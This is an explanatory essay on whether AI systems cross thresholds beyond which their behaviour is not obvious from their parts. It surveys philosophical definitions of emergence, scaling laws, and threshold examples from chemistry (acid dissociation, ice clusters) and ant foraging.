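# Whether AI systems pass a threshold beyond which their behaviour is not obvious from their parts

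## What it means for behaviour to be non-obvious from the parts

Emergence is when a whole has properties or behaviour that its parts lack. Table salt seasons food, but it is made of sodium, a metal that reacts violently with water, and chlorine, a poisonous gas. The English writer George Henry Lewes gave the word its philosophical sense in 1875, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* (2002), and scientists in many fields have since borrowed it. AI researchers use the word when a language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, does something that its developers neither programmed nor expected. It matters whether such systems pass a threshold beyond which nobody can work out their behaviour from their parts, because developers would then have to run a system to learn what it will do.

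Taken literally, the definition covers almost everything, because nearly every whole has some property that its parts lack. A simple mobile robot shows why a narrower definition is needed. It runs two control programs at once, one that steers it away from obstacles and one that steers it towards walls, and it ends up travelling alongside the wall. Neither program contains an instruction to follow a wall, but anyone who is told what the two programs do can guess the result.

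Langton's ant is a marker that moves one cell at a time across a simulated grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. There are no other rules. For about ten thousand moves the ant leaves an untidy blot, and then it begins to build a "highway", a strip of fixed width and repeating pattern that runs in one direction forever. Hardly anyone would guess this from the rules. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) classed the ant's highway as emergent, but not the robot's wall-following.

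### The parts of an AI system

The parts of Langton's ant are easy to name. Those of an AI system are harder, and the choice affects what counts as obvious.

A language model is a neural network, which is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Large models have many billions of them. Text enters and leaves the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the network processes a large amount of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how inaccurate these predictions are. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss at that position is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Developers average the loss over many positions, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights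 by small amounts to lower the average.

Developers can often forecast the loss of a large model before they build it. They train a series of smaller models, plot loss against size and fit a curve, called a scaling law. A common form is L(N) = E + A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters, E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and A and α are fitted constants. If α is 0.1, a model ten times larger has about a fifth less loss above E. Similar curves relate loss to the amount of data or computation. All of these curves describe an average over every kind of text, and the formula has no term for particular behaviours such as addition, chess or deceit. After this main training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

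An observer who wants to infer behaviour from parts can start from the training recipe and data, which include the layout and size of the network, the text and the loss, or from the trained weights, and try to work out what they will do with a given input. Where several models work together, each model is a part, and someone may know how each acts alone without knowing what the group will do. Whether behaviour is obvious can depend on which parts the observer starts from. For example, someone who sees that every fine-tuning example is in French will expect answers in French, though nobody could tell this by reading the weights.

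### Six attempts at a definition

In October 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers, then a graduate student, posted *Thoughts on emergence* to an internet discussion group. The note (Chalmers, 1990) works through six definitions of emergence, beginning with two that he thought unsatisfactory. The first defines emergent properties as those that even the most sophisticated deduction from the parts could never reach, but there is no evidence that any exist, leaving aside the hard case of consciousness. The second defines them as properties that the parts lack, which is too broad to be interesting because even filing cabinets and packs of cards have many such properties.

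Chalmers looked for a middle ground using four examples, which he reprinted with the note in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). The examples are evolution, neural networks, the Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die by one fixed rule) and a computer operating system that overloads when about 35 people are using it, which he borrowed from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. In each case, a sufficiently patient person could deduce the behaviour from low-level facts. Chalmers therefore tried "deducible but not reducible" as his third definition. He gave it up because reduction is almost as murky an idea as emergence itself, and it was unclear how the Game of Life or the operating system would fit the definition.

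Chalmers's fourth attempt at a definition was that emergent properties are "interesting, non-obvious consequences of low-level properties". He also claimed that emergence is a psychological property. Whether something counts as emergent depends partly on how interesting an observer finds the high-level property and partly on how hard that observer finds it to deduce. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, has a property that its components lack, but nobody calls that property emergent because it follows so plainly from the components. If Chalmers is right, we can say whether a system's behaviour is emergent only for a particular observer, and the answer can change when that observer learns something, even if the system stays the same.

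Chalmers was not satisfied with this version either. High-level physical properties are usually non-obvious consequences of low-level ones, yet it sounds wrong to call the output of an accounting program written in COBOL (an old business programming language) an emergent property of the computer's circuits. The circuits are simple, but the result is complex because a programmer has arranged them in a complicated way. He therefore proposed a fifth definition, in which simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting function. The operating system still did not fit, since its design is complicated. Under his sixth definition, a system is emergent when its designer follows certain principles and interesting properties arise that were not among the designer's goals. The operating system fits this definition because nobody designed the figure of 35 users into it.

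Chalmers counted neural networks among the clear cases of simple mechanisms simply combined. For a language model, that is true of the training recipe, which a textbook can set out in a few pages. It is much less true of the trained weights, which resemble the COBOL program in having an enormously complicated arrangement, even though no programmer wrote it. The purpose-based definition depends just as much on how we describe the system. Chalmers observed that intelligence is an emergent result of evolution if evolution's goal is to copy genes, but not if its goal is to produce strong, fast, intelligent animals. Similarly, skill at arithmetic is not part of the goal of predicting the next token, but it is very much part of the goal of a company that wants to sell a useful assistant.

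He finally preferred the simple-rules definition as the core of the idea and the purpose-based one as its wider form, though he doubted that any single definition would be enough. The fourth definition is still the most useful for questions about AI, provided we specify the observer and drop the requirement that the behaviour be interesting. Behaviour is then non-obvious when a specified observer who knows the parts and how they interact does not infer it in advance.

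### A test with an observer in it

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère worked in artificial life, a field whose members build lifelike behaviour in software and robots, and they thought that their colleagues used the word emergence far too freely. When a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, they remarked, the programmer sighs and looks for the bug; when a group of simulated creatures does so, the researcher writes a paper. Their remedy took after Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which a judge's verdict takes the place of a definition. The test of Ronald and colleagues has three conditions:

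- Design: a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the running system as a whole, in a language L2.
- Surprise: L1 and L2 are different languages, and the causal link between the interactions and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

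For Langton's ant, L1 contains single moves and colours, and L2 contains highways. The wall-following robot also has two languages, since it never senses its distance from the wall as such and neither control program uses that distance. The roboticist Luc Steels had called its behaviour emergent for this reason. Ronald and colleagues agreed that the languages differ but concluded that the robot fails their test, because an observer who knows the two programs can readily deduce what they do together.

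People are easily surprised, so the test depends on how long the surprise lasts once the observer has thought about the design. Surprise can also fade across a whole profession. In 1987 Craig Reynolds produced lifelike flocks of simulated birds from three steering rules: avoid crowding, match the neighbours' heading, and move towards their average position. Ronald and colleagues held that this was a clear case of emergence when Reynolds reported it but arguably no longer was by the time they wrote, because computer animators everywhere had come to use the method. Since such a test may seem too subjective for science, they suggested that observers write down what they expect before the system runs, so that other people can check whether the result differs from the forecast.

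The test was meant for things that people build, which limits its use in comparing AI with nature, since neither salt nor an ant colony has a designer. Applying it to them requires replacing the designer's language with a scientist's description of the parts. This substitution seems fair, because the surprise condition concerns only what the observer knows.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, later applied the test to neural networks that recognise handwriting, counting the weights among the parts. They argued that an observer who knows every weight still marvels that the network can classify characters it was not trained on, and cannot fully explain or predict what it does without carrying out the exact computation. The verdict that the network passes is reasonable, but "knows" means something different here than it did for the ant. Nobody can hold even a few thousand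 weights in mind at once, as a person can with the ant's rules, so part of the surprise must come from the number of weights.

Ronald and Sipper drew a further distinction in their paper, using two imaginary commissions. A mail cart that follows painted lines round an office should never surprise the engineer who laid the lines. A rubbish-collecting robot can, if the engineer evolved its control program by trial and selection. Tests show that the robot picks up 72 per cent of the litter, which delights the client, but the engineer cannot explain this performance in terms of sensors and motors. Ronald and Sipper called this "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer expected the method to work but cannot say why it did. They concluded that such a product needs far stricter testing before sale than one whose designers have a theory of how it works.

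### Weak and strong emergence

Mark Bedau, a philosopher at Reed College, wanted a notion that, unlike those so far, did not depend on an observer. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) describes a system made of small parts and a rule, the microdynamic, that fixes how the states of the parts change over time. A macrostate is a state of the whole that consists entirely of states of the parts, such as the number of living cells in the Game of Life. It is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. External conditions include the starting state and anything that later enters from outside.

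A simulation applies the rule one step at a time, so predicting further ahead takes more work. Bedau insisted that this does not depend on human limitations, since a calculator of unlimited speed would finish sooner than a person but would still have to go through the steps. His criterion is whether a shorter derivation exists, regardless of whether anyone has looked for it. Some philosophers doubt that this makes his definition independent of the observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites an objection Jessica Wilson published in 2013 that a definition based on what one can and cannot derive describes knowledge, whatever its author intended.

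In 2002 Chalmers used "weak emergence" differently, to mean that truths about the whole are unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. This definition depends on what the observer expects. A reader who has seen Langton's ant before expects the highway, so for that reader it is less emergent in Chalmers's sense. It is still weakly emergent in Bedau's sense because, as far as anyone knows, the only way to derive the highway from the rules is to run them. It is safer to use "weak emergence" in Bedau's sense and keep "non-obvious" for what depends on the observer.

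Bedau admitted that simulation produces a mass of accidental detail and can hide a simpler explanation at the level of the whole. Such an explanation uses a coarse-grained description, which predicts the behaviour of the whole from a few variables without tracking each part. A scaling law, for example, predicts a network's loss from its size without using the individual weights.

A phenomenon is strongly emergent, in Chalmers's formulation, when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the parts. The philosopher C. D. Broad, who in 1925 thought that chemistry might supply examples, held that each such case needs its own basic law connecting the parts to the whole. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, even a perfect reasoner with complete knowledge of the parts would have to observe the whole to learn how it behaves. Chalmers believes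 that there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau criticised a version in which the whole also acts on its parts with a causal power that does not come from them, calling it "uncomfortably like magic". He added that recent defenders all cited the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them then about 25 years old, and that no active research programme had grown from those papers.

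Strong emergence can be set aside for the behaviour of AI systems, whatever one thinks about consciousness. A language model runs on a computer that performs arithmetic, and its output follows from the weights, the input and the random numbers that the program uses to choose among likely tokens. The output can therefore be deduced in principle, though the deduction may be laborious and explain little.

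### Whether the word explains anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and reasoning, argued in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that most talk of emergence is empty. He objected to using "emergence" as an explanation in itself. Someone who learns that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon can make no new predictions, yet feels that the matter is settled. He accepted the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, as when someone says that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms and then points to quantum electrodynamics, which others can judge. He suggested deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether the sentence conveys any less.

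In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, DragonGod, a pseudonymous contributor to the same web forum, LessWrong, compared "emergent" to "recursive" in programming. Learning that a sorting method is recursive, meaning that it works by applying itself to smaller versions of the problem, doesn't tell a programmer how to write it, but it does narrow the search. Calling a property emergent similarly narrows the possibilities, because it implies that the parts have none of the property at all. The claim that consciousness emerges from the brain would therefore be false if single neurons were slightly conscious. Size and mass are not emergent on this definition, because particles have them too. A commenter pointed out that having a mass above one kilogram is a property of a brain and of no neuron in it, so the definition makes it as emergent as the ability to enjoy Mozart. If the definition includes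 both, calling consciousness emergent only repeats that brains are conscious and neurons are not.

A later discussion, *Is Emergence Magic?*, instead criticizes Yudkowsky for choosing easy opponents and not addressing the leading defenders of emergence. It quotes an exchange in which a reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the problem was that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were also examples.

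Yudkowsky's objection holds against the word "emergent" used alone, but less well against Broad's and Bedau's more specific claims. Broad's claim about chemistry was definite enough for later physics to contradict it. Bedau's definition excludes many behaviours, since anyone who finds a short formula for a supposedly emergent behaviour has shown that it was not weakly emergent. Ronald and colleagues had already warned that calling something emergent is no reason to stop explaining it. Calling a model's new skill emergent describes how much somebody knows about the skill, but doesn't explain where it came from or predict which skill will come next.

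### What a claim about a threshold has to state

The claim that AI systems pass a threshold is stronger than the claim that they have emergent behaviour, and physicists have terms for what it adds. The control parameter is the quantity someone varies, and the order parameter is the quantity they measure to see whether the behaviour of the whole has changed. A threshold is a value, or a narrow range of values, of the control parameter at which the order parameter changes markedly. In Hofstadter's operating system, the control parameter is the number of users, the order parameter could be the computer's response time, and the threshold is about 35 users.

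The choice of measure matters even in a case this simple. An operator who plots the average response time against the number of users may see a curve that bends upwards over a range of several users. If the operator instead plots the share of users who wait longer than ten seconds, the same data may show a jump from almost none to almost all.

The claim that "large models show emergent abilities" is therefore too vague to check. A checkable claim would be that, as the number of parameters grows, accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rises steeply within a narrow range of sizes, and that a forecaster who knew the training recipe and the results of all smaller models would not have predicted where. This specifies the behaviour, the parts from which the forecaster reasons, the forecaster, and the quantity that varies. Changing any of these may change the answer. A forecaster who could also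 inspect the weights of the smaller models might predict the rise, and accuracy might climb smoothly if the experimenter varied the amount of training and kept the size fixed.

Such a claim also conflates three properties. Behaviour is sudden if the order parameter changes steeply as the control parameter moves, which can be seen on a graph whatever anyone believed. It is unforeseen if the stated observer did not predict it. It is unexplained if the observer cannot trace it to the parts even after seeing it. A household fuse blows suddenly, but every electrician foresees this and can explain it. The overload at 35 users was sudden and unplanned, but an engineer with the machine's records could work out afterwards why it happened at that number. The evolved rubbish collector did what its maker hoped, but its maker could not explain it. A skill that improves a little with every new model, and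 that nobody thinks to measure until it is already strong, is unforeseen but not sudden. A steep line on a chart of model performance is therefore good evidence of suddenness on the chosen measure, but it does not show whether anyone could have predicted where the line would rise.

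## How salt, water and ice differ from their atoms and molecules

Philosophers first developed the idea of emergence by thinking about chemical compounds. They doubted that anyone could deduce a compound's properties from its elements. Scientists later calculated many of those properties and determined how many molecules are needed for some of them to appear.

### Mill and Broad on compounds

John Stuart Mill's *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), distinguished two ways in which causes act together. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have arrived had the forces acted one after the other. The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, so anyone who knows each force can work out the result. Mill thought chemistry breaks this rule. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen,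 and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of lead and acetic acid. A chemist had to try a new combination to find out what it would produce.

Mill pointed out that some properties do add up, since a compound weighs exactly as much as its elements. He also described what would now be called a threshold. He imagined a body that expands when given a certain quantity of heat, melts when given twice as much, and decomposes when given three times as much. He observed that the effects stop being proportional to their cause at precisely the point where the body becomes subject to new laws.

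Mill limited his claim about chemistry to "the present state of our knowledge". He thought chemists might one day find general laws that would let them predict a compound before making it, and from John Dalton's law of definite proportions they already knew in what quantities elements combine. He was firmer about living things, and thought nobody would ever deduce their laws from the laws of their ingredients alone.

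Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, argued that explaining a whole requires knowing both how its parts behave separately and the law by which their behaviours combine. That law does not follow from the separate behaviours. For example, someone who has measured the flow from each of two taps cannot deduce that both together will deliver the sum, because the taps may share a pipe. People already know the law of combination for machines from other cases, so someone who has never seen a clock can predict how it will run from a description of its springs and wheels. Broad knew of no such law in chemistry. A chemist could study silver, chlorine and all their other compounds and still be unable to predict the properties of silver chloride.

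Broad meant strong emergence, and his perfect reasoner was a "mathematical archangel" who can see atoms and carry out any calculation. If the properties of silver chloride are emergent in this sense, the archangel needs a sample to learn them, just as a chemist does. The archangel can deduce them without a sample if all atoms consist of charged particles that obey a single set of laws, except for how a substance smells or looks to us. For example, the archangel could deduce that ammonia dissolves in water and affects the nerves of the nose, but not what it smells like.

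Broad did not claim to know which alternative was true. He thought it very probable that all atoms consist of charged particles. He said only that, "so far as we know at present", nobody could deduce the behaviour of common salt.

### The answer from quantum mechanics

Physicists soon had a theory of how those charged particles combine. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms, to calculate the bond in a hydrogen molecule from its two nuclei and two electrons. Hendry's *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation* opens with Paul Dirac's 1929 claim that physicists now had the laws needed for "the whole of chemistry". Dirac thought the remaining difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve.

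The theory explains why salt is so unlike its elements. A sodium atom holds one of its eleven electrons loosely, and a chlorine atom has room for one more. Moving the electron from sodium to chlorine takes some energy, but it leaves two oppositely charged atoms, or ions, which release more energy than that as their attraction pulls them together. Sodium metal reacts violently with water because it gives up that electron so readily, and chlorine gas damages the lungs because it takes electrons from living tissue. In salt the transfer has already happened, so neither ion behaves like the element it came from.

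This explanation starts from nuclei and electrons, whereas Mill and Broad started from the elements in bulk, as a chemist handles them. Someone who knows only how bulk sodium and chlorine behave is no better able to predict the properties of salt than Mill was.

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992) that quantum mechanics, rather than philosophical criticism, ended the movement to which Mill and Broad belonged. Broad's 1925 book was its last major work. McLaughlin thought their position was coherent but false. It allowed for "configurational forces", which act only when particles are arranged in certain ways, but quantum mechanics let physicists explain chemical bonds without them.

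Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute this history. They found no evidence that people at the time saw quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism. Several writers welcomed it as support, and Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, held that biology must take the existence of life as a starting point that nobody can explain. Hilbert and Sartenaer instead attribute emergentism's decline to philosophers such as Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap, whose allies regarded emergence as incoherent or unscientific. They seem to be right that McLaughlin offered little evidence about what people thought. However, they do not contest his separate claim that emergentism is false, and why philosophers lost interest in it does not affect whether anyone can calculate the properties of silver chloride.

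Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry at Durham University, raises a more serious difficulty. He denies that quantum mechanics has reduced chemistry to physics, because chemists put the structure of a molecule into their calculations instead of deriving it. Two compounds that Broad mentioned, acetone and propionaldehyde, illustrate the problem. A molecule of either contains three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but the atoms are joined differently and the two substances behave differently. To apply quantum mechanics, a physicist writes down the molecule's Hamiltonian, an expression for its total energy:

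H = (kinetic energy of all nuclei and electrons) + (energy of their electric attractions and repulsions)

This expression depends on the number, masses and charges of the particles, and has no term for which atom is joined to which. Both molecules have the same ten nuclei and 32 electrons, so they have the same Hamiltonian. *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* (Scerri, 2024) explains that this is true of all compounds that share a formula but differ in structure.

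Chemists get round this with the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons, so chemists treat them as fixed in some arrangement R and calculate the molecule's energy, E(R). Repeating this for many arrangements produces a landscape of energies in which each valley is a stable structure. Acetone and propionaldehyde lie in different valleys. Critics object that fixing the nuclei assumes what needs explaining, since in quantum mechanics nuclei, like electrons, need not have definite positions.

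The objection counts against the claim that chemists have strictly derived structure from quantum mechanics, but it gives much less support to Broad's view. The chemist does not have to copy the arrangement from a sample, because a computer can try many arrangements and find the valleys in energy. A particular bottle of liquid occupies one valley or another depending on how somebody made it, just as the pattern in the Game of Life depends on the starting cells. Chemists also make the same assumption for every molecule, that nuclei have fairly definite positions, whereas Broad's theory would require a separate law for silver chloride that nobody could discover without studying silver chloride itself.

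A successful calculation may still leave a chemist dissatisfied. Hendry describes how two quantum chemists disagreed about models of bonding. John Slater wanted the models to follow rigorously from fundamental principles, while Charles Coulson wanted them to connect with the explanations that chemists already used. A calculation can show that one structure has less energy than another without giving a reason that applies to other molecules, so a result can be predicted but still partly unexplained.

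### How many water molecules make an acid

Hydrogen chloride is a gas whose molecules have one hydrogen atom and one chlorine atom. In a glass of water, almost every molecule of it splits. The hydrogen nucleus, a proton, joins a water molecule to form hydronium, H₃O⁺, and leaves behind a chloride ion, Cl⁻. This process, called dissociation, makes hydrochloric acid an acid. *Nuclear Quantum Effects in the Ionic Dissociation Dynamics of HCl* (2025) notes that a single water molecule is not enough to cause it. The number of water molecules can therefore serve as a control parameter, and the order parameter is whether the proton has moved.

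Gutberlet, Schwaab and colleagues, in *Aggregation-induced dissociation of HCl(H2O)4 below 1 K* (2009), put the threshold at four water molecules. They assembled the clusters inside droplets of liquid helium, which pick up stray molecules one at a time and cool them to less than a degree above absolute zero. When a proton moves from hydrogen chloride to water, it forms hydronium, which can be detected because it absorbs infrared light at characteristic frequencies. The team also simulated the process, and *Formation of the smallest droplet of acid* (2009), an announcement from Ruhr University Bochum, reports that the simulated proton moved exactly when the fourth water molecule arrived. At such temperatures there is almost no heat to start a reaction, and the researchers concluded that the molecule's arrival itself sets it off.

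The order in which the molecules arrive also matters. In later work with helium droplets, hydrogen chloride dissociated when four water molecules joined it one by one, but stayed whole when the water molecules had formed a ring before it arrived. Two clusters of the same molecules can therefore differ in whether they contain dissociated acid.

In *Electric nuclear quadrupole coupling reveals dissociation of HCl* (2024), Fan Xie, Denis Tikhonov and Melanie Schnell used another method and found a threshold of five water molecules. They fired a jet of water vapour and hydrogen chloride into a vacuum, where it formed very cold clusters with between one and seven water molecules, and used microwaves to measure how the clusters rotated. The nucleus of a chlorine atom is not perfectly round, so the electric charges around it slightly alter the frequencies of rotation. This shift shows whether the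 chlorine is still bonded to its hydrogen. The bond was intact in clusters with up to four water molecules and broken in those with five or more. DESY, the German laboratory where Xie and Schnell work, attributes the change to an arrangement of three hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that link neighbouring water molecules.

The two experiments disagree about clusters with four water molecules, perhaps because they assembled the clusters differently, and the order in which molecules arrive matters greatly in helium. The experiments also found different products. The Bochum team reported ions with water between them, whereas the jet produced only "contact ion pairs", in which the proton has joined a water molecule but still sits next to the chloride. If only fully separated ions counted, the jet experiment would have shown no threshold, even with seven water molecules. Physics Today's *Five-molecule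 water clusters show liquid-like properties* attributes the absence of such ions to the extreme cold and says they should be plentiful under ordinary conditions.

The threshold also depends on temperature. Pérez de Tudela and Marx (2020), in *Generating Excess Protons in Microsolvated Acid Clusters under Ambient Conditions*, simulated the clusters at 300 K, about room temperature, and found that dissociation requires six water molecules. Heating the cluster with four water molecules makes the proton return to the chlorine. At a fixed temperature, a cluster's stable state is the one with the lowest free energy, F = U − TS, where U is the energy, T the temperature, and S the entropy, which measures how many ways the molecules can arrange themselves. Near absolute zero, TS is tiny, so the stable state is the one with the lowest energy. As T rises, entropy has a larger effect, which favours the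 intact acid molecule if it leaves the surrounding water more ways to arrange itself.

### How many make ice

Ordinary ice, which chemists call ice I, is a regular lattice of water molecules. One molecule cannot form a lattice, so there must be a smallest cluster that can freeze. Experiments in the 1980s led to an estimate that this cluster has between 200 and 1,000 molecules. In 2012 Pradzynski and colleagues saw signs of ice in clusters of about 275 molecules. This was an upper limit on the smallest size, since smaller clusters might have frozen if they had cooled more slowly.

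Moberg, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *The end of ice I*, reduced the number to about 90. They let a mixture of water vapour and argon expand through a narrow nozzle, which cooled it and made the water gather into clusters. They kept the pressure low to slow the cooling, and the clusters reached a final temperature of about 150 K (−123 °C). Each cluster then picked up a sodium atom, so a weak ultraviolet laser could charge the cluster without breaking it, and a mass spectrometer sorted the charged clusters by size. Just before the ultraviolet pulse, an infrared laser heated any clusters that absorbed its light. Heated clusters became charged more easily, so the team could see which infrared frequencies clusters of each size absorbed.

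The bond between oxygen and hydrogen vibrates at a lower frequency in ice than in disordered water. This shift first appeared in clusters of 80 to 100 molecules. A second sign of ordering came from hydrogen atoms at the surface that have no neighbour to bond with. Absorption by these atoms strengthened as clusters grew, as it would if an ordered core were forming, even though larger clusters have proportionally less surface. Both signs disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with rapid cooling. Fast-cooled clusters of up to 400 molecules stayed disordered because their molecules had no time to form a lattice.

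Ice first appears in clusters of about 90 molecules, but between 90 and 150 molecules the beam contained a mixture of largely crystalline and wholly disordered clusters. Moberg and colleagues matched their measurements with simulated spectra that assumed a fifth of the clusters were crystalline at 90 molecules and four fifths at 159. Those shares were in line with calculated energies, but nobody counted frozen clusters directly. The calculations also suggest that a cluster of this size, held slightly below its freezing point, alternates between liquid and crystal.

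A glass of water never does this, for a reason that applies to any substance. Freezing is a phase transition, a change between kinds of collective behaviour that becomes truly sharp only as the system grows without limit. If ΔF is the free energy of the crystal minus that of the liquid, a small cluster spends this share of its time frozen:

share frozen = 1 / (1 + e^(ΔF/kT))

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At the freezing point ΔF is zero, and a cluster is frozen half the time. If ΔF is −kT for some cluster one degree below that point, the cluster is frozen 73 per cent of the time. At the same temperature, a cluster with ten times as many molecules has a ΔF roughly ten times as large and is frozen about 99.995 per cent of the time. In a visible drop, the change from almost never frozen to almost always frozen happens over a temperature range too small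 to measure. The odds of being frozen therefore change gradually with temperature in the smallest clusters, and more sharply as molecules are added.

Water has no single size at which it starts to behave like water. Clusters change from flat to three-dimensional shapes at six molecules, hydrogen chloride dissociates with four to six water molecules, and ice forms with about 90. Weight, which Mill used to show that some effects simply add, has no threshold. Even for one property, the threshold depends on the temperature, the cooling rate and the order in which the molecules arrive.

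### What later chemists could calculate

Chemists today can often calculate what two substances will do when mixed, which Mill's chemist could learn only by mixing them. *Mechanism of ionic dissociation of HCl in the smallest water clusters* (2024) describes simulations that calculate the forces on the atoms from quantum mechanics at each step. The hydrogen chloride stayed intact when the third water molecule joined the cluster and dissociated when the fourth did. This result agrees with the helium experiment but came 15 years later, so it shows that the threshold follows from the parts, but not that anyone foresaw it.

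Such a simulation follows every atom, but some questions about clusters have shorter answers. Small clusters melt at lower temperatures than large ones because more of their molecules lie at the surface, where they have fewer neighbours to hold them in place. The surface share of a roughly round cluster of n molecules falls in proportion to the cube root of n, which suggests a simple formula:

melting point ≈ 273 K × (1 − c / n^(1/3))

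With c set at 2.19, the formula gives 140 K for 90 molecules and 128 K for 70. These match the estimates that Moberg and colleagues quote from a more careful analysis of the same kind, which are uncertain by eight or nine degrees. The formula is a coarse-grained description because it uses the number of molecules and ignores their positions.

Before the 2019 experiment, Bernhard Bandow and Bernd Hartke had searched by computer for the lowest-energy arrangements of water molecules. They predicted that clusters with a core of ice would begin to be about as stable as disordered ones at around 90 molecules, and the experiment supported their prediction. Other simulations had put the smallest frozen cluster between about 100 and 137 molecules, or between 123 and 293. Earlier experiments had given only upper limits, so a chemist who read all of these predictions before 2019 could have expected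 a threshold between 90 and 300 molecules, but could not have been sure which prediction was right.

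## How ant colonies and bacteria change behaviour at a certain number

Some groups of living things change their behaviour once they have enough members, just as water needs about 90 molecules to freeze. Pharaoh's ants follow scent trails to food when their colony is large but search separately when it is small. The marine bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* glows only when it is crowded. Biologists can trace both changes to what single ants and single cells do. Recent experiments suggest that they were wrong to think they could do the same for marching locusts.

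### The Pharaoh's ant experiment

An ant that has found food lays down a pheromone, a scent that other ants follow. Those ants add their own scent, which attracts more ants. But the scent evaporates quickly, so a trail lasts only if enough ants keep renewing it.

Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks (2001), in *Phase transition between disordered and ordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants*, tested how many ants a colony needs for ordered foraging. Myers (2006) describes the set-up in *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations*. Beekman's team put a nest inside a large plastic box, placed a feeder of sugar solution 50 cm away, and counted the ants at the feeder at fixed intervals. They also counted ants without a feeder, to estimate how often an ant would find the food by chance. They varied the number of ants in the colony (the control parameter) and measured the increase in ants at the feeder (the order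 parameter).

According to the summary in *How many more is different?* (Calvert, Richa and Randall, 2025), colonies of 700 or more ants foraged with trails, while colonies of 600 or fewer did not. The change was less clear in single trials, where some of the larger colonies failed to form a trail. Myers suggests that this may be because only some of the ants in a colony forage, so a large colony with few foragers would behave like a smaller one.

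A second experiment tested whether the starting conditions matter. The team placed the feeder beside the nest until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moved it back to 50 cm. This head start made no significant difference to colonies of 300 ants. In colonies of 700, the number of ants at the feeder rose by an average of 4.6 with a head start and 2.6 without one. Beekman and colleagues concluded that foraging shows hysteresis, meaning that it depends on the colony's history as well as on present conditions. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for a minimum colony size, because the averages differed by only two ants and Myers gives a spread of 3.3 around each.

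### Why small colonies cannot keep a trail

Beekman and colleagues explained the result with an equation for the number of ants on the trail:

dx/dt = (α + βx)(n − x) − sx/(s + x)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the number on the trail changes, here taken per minute. The other terms are:

- x is the number of ants on the trail, and n is the number in the colony, so n − x ants are free to join.
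- α is the chance per minute that a free ant finds the food by itself.
- βx is the chance per minute that a free ant finds the food by following the trail. It grows with x because more ants lay more scent.
- s/(s + x) is the rate at which each ant on the trail loses it. It is close to 1 when the trail is nearly empty, falls to one half when x equals s, and becomes small on a busy trail. Multiplying it by x gives the total number of ants that leave per minute.

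Suppose that α and β are both 0.001 and s is 100. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. The table shows how many ants join and leave the trail per minute.

| Ants in colony | 20 on the trail: join | 20 on the trail: leave | 100 on the trail: join | 100 on the trail: leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.9 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 50.0 |
| 700 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| 1,200 | 24.8 | 16.7 | 111.1 | 50.0 |

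The number of ants leaving the trail depends only on how many are already on it, but more ants join in a larger colony because more are free to come across the scent. In the colony of 300, more ants leave than join even when 100 are on the trail, so the trail dies out however it began. In the colony of 1,200, more ants join than leave from the start, and the trail grows until most of the colony is on it.

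In the colony of 700, a trail of 20 ants shrinks and a trail of 100 grows, with the tipping point at about 51. With these values, a colony of fewer than about 530 ants can never keep a trail, and one of more than about 840 always forms one. In between, the outcome depends on how many ants find the food early on, which is why a head start could help. The equation exaggerates the size of the trail because it treats every ant as a possible forager.

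Calvert and colleagues simplified the equation by assuming that ants leave a busy trail at a constant total rate of s. This gave them a formula for the smallest colony that can keep a trail:

critical number ≈ 2√(s/β) − α/β

With α = 0.03, β = 0.002 and s = 2, the formula gives a threshold of about 48 ants. In a simulation where ants join and leave at random, trails appeared at around 50. The threshold in this model is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because it can be calculated from the formula without simulating the colony.

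Someone who knows only that ants lay and follow a scent that evaporates could guess that a colony needs some minimum size, but would need to know the rates of these processes to tell whether that size is 70 or 7,000. The rates depend partly on the surroundings. Calvert and colleagues note that the critical number varies with how fast the scent evaporates and with the shape of the arena, so the figure of 600 to 700 depends on the laboratory box used as well as on the species.

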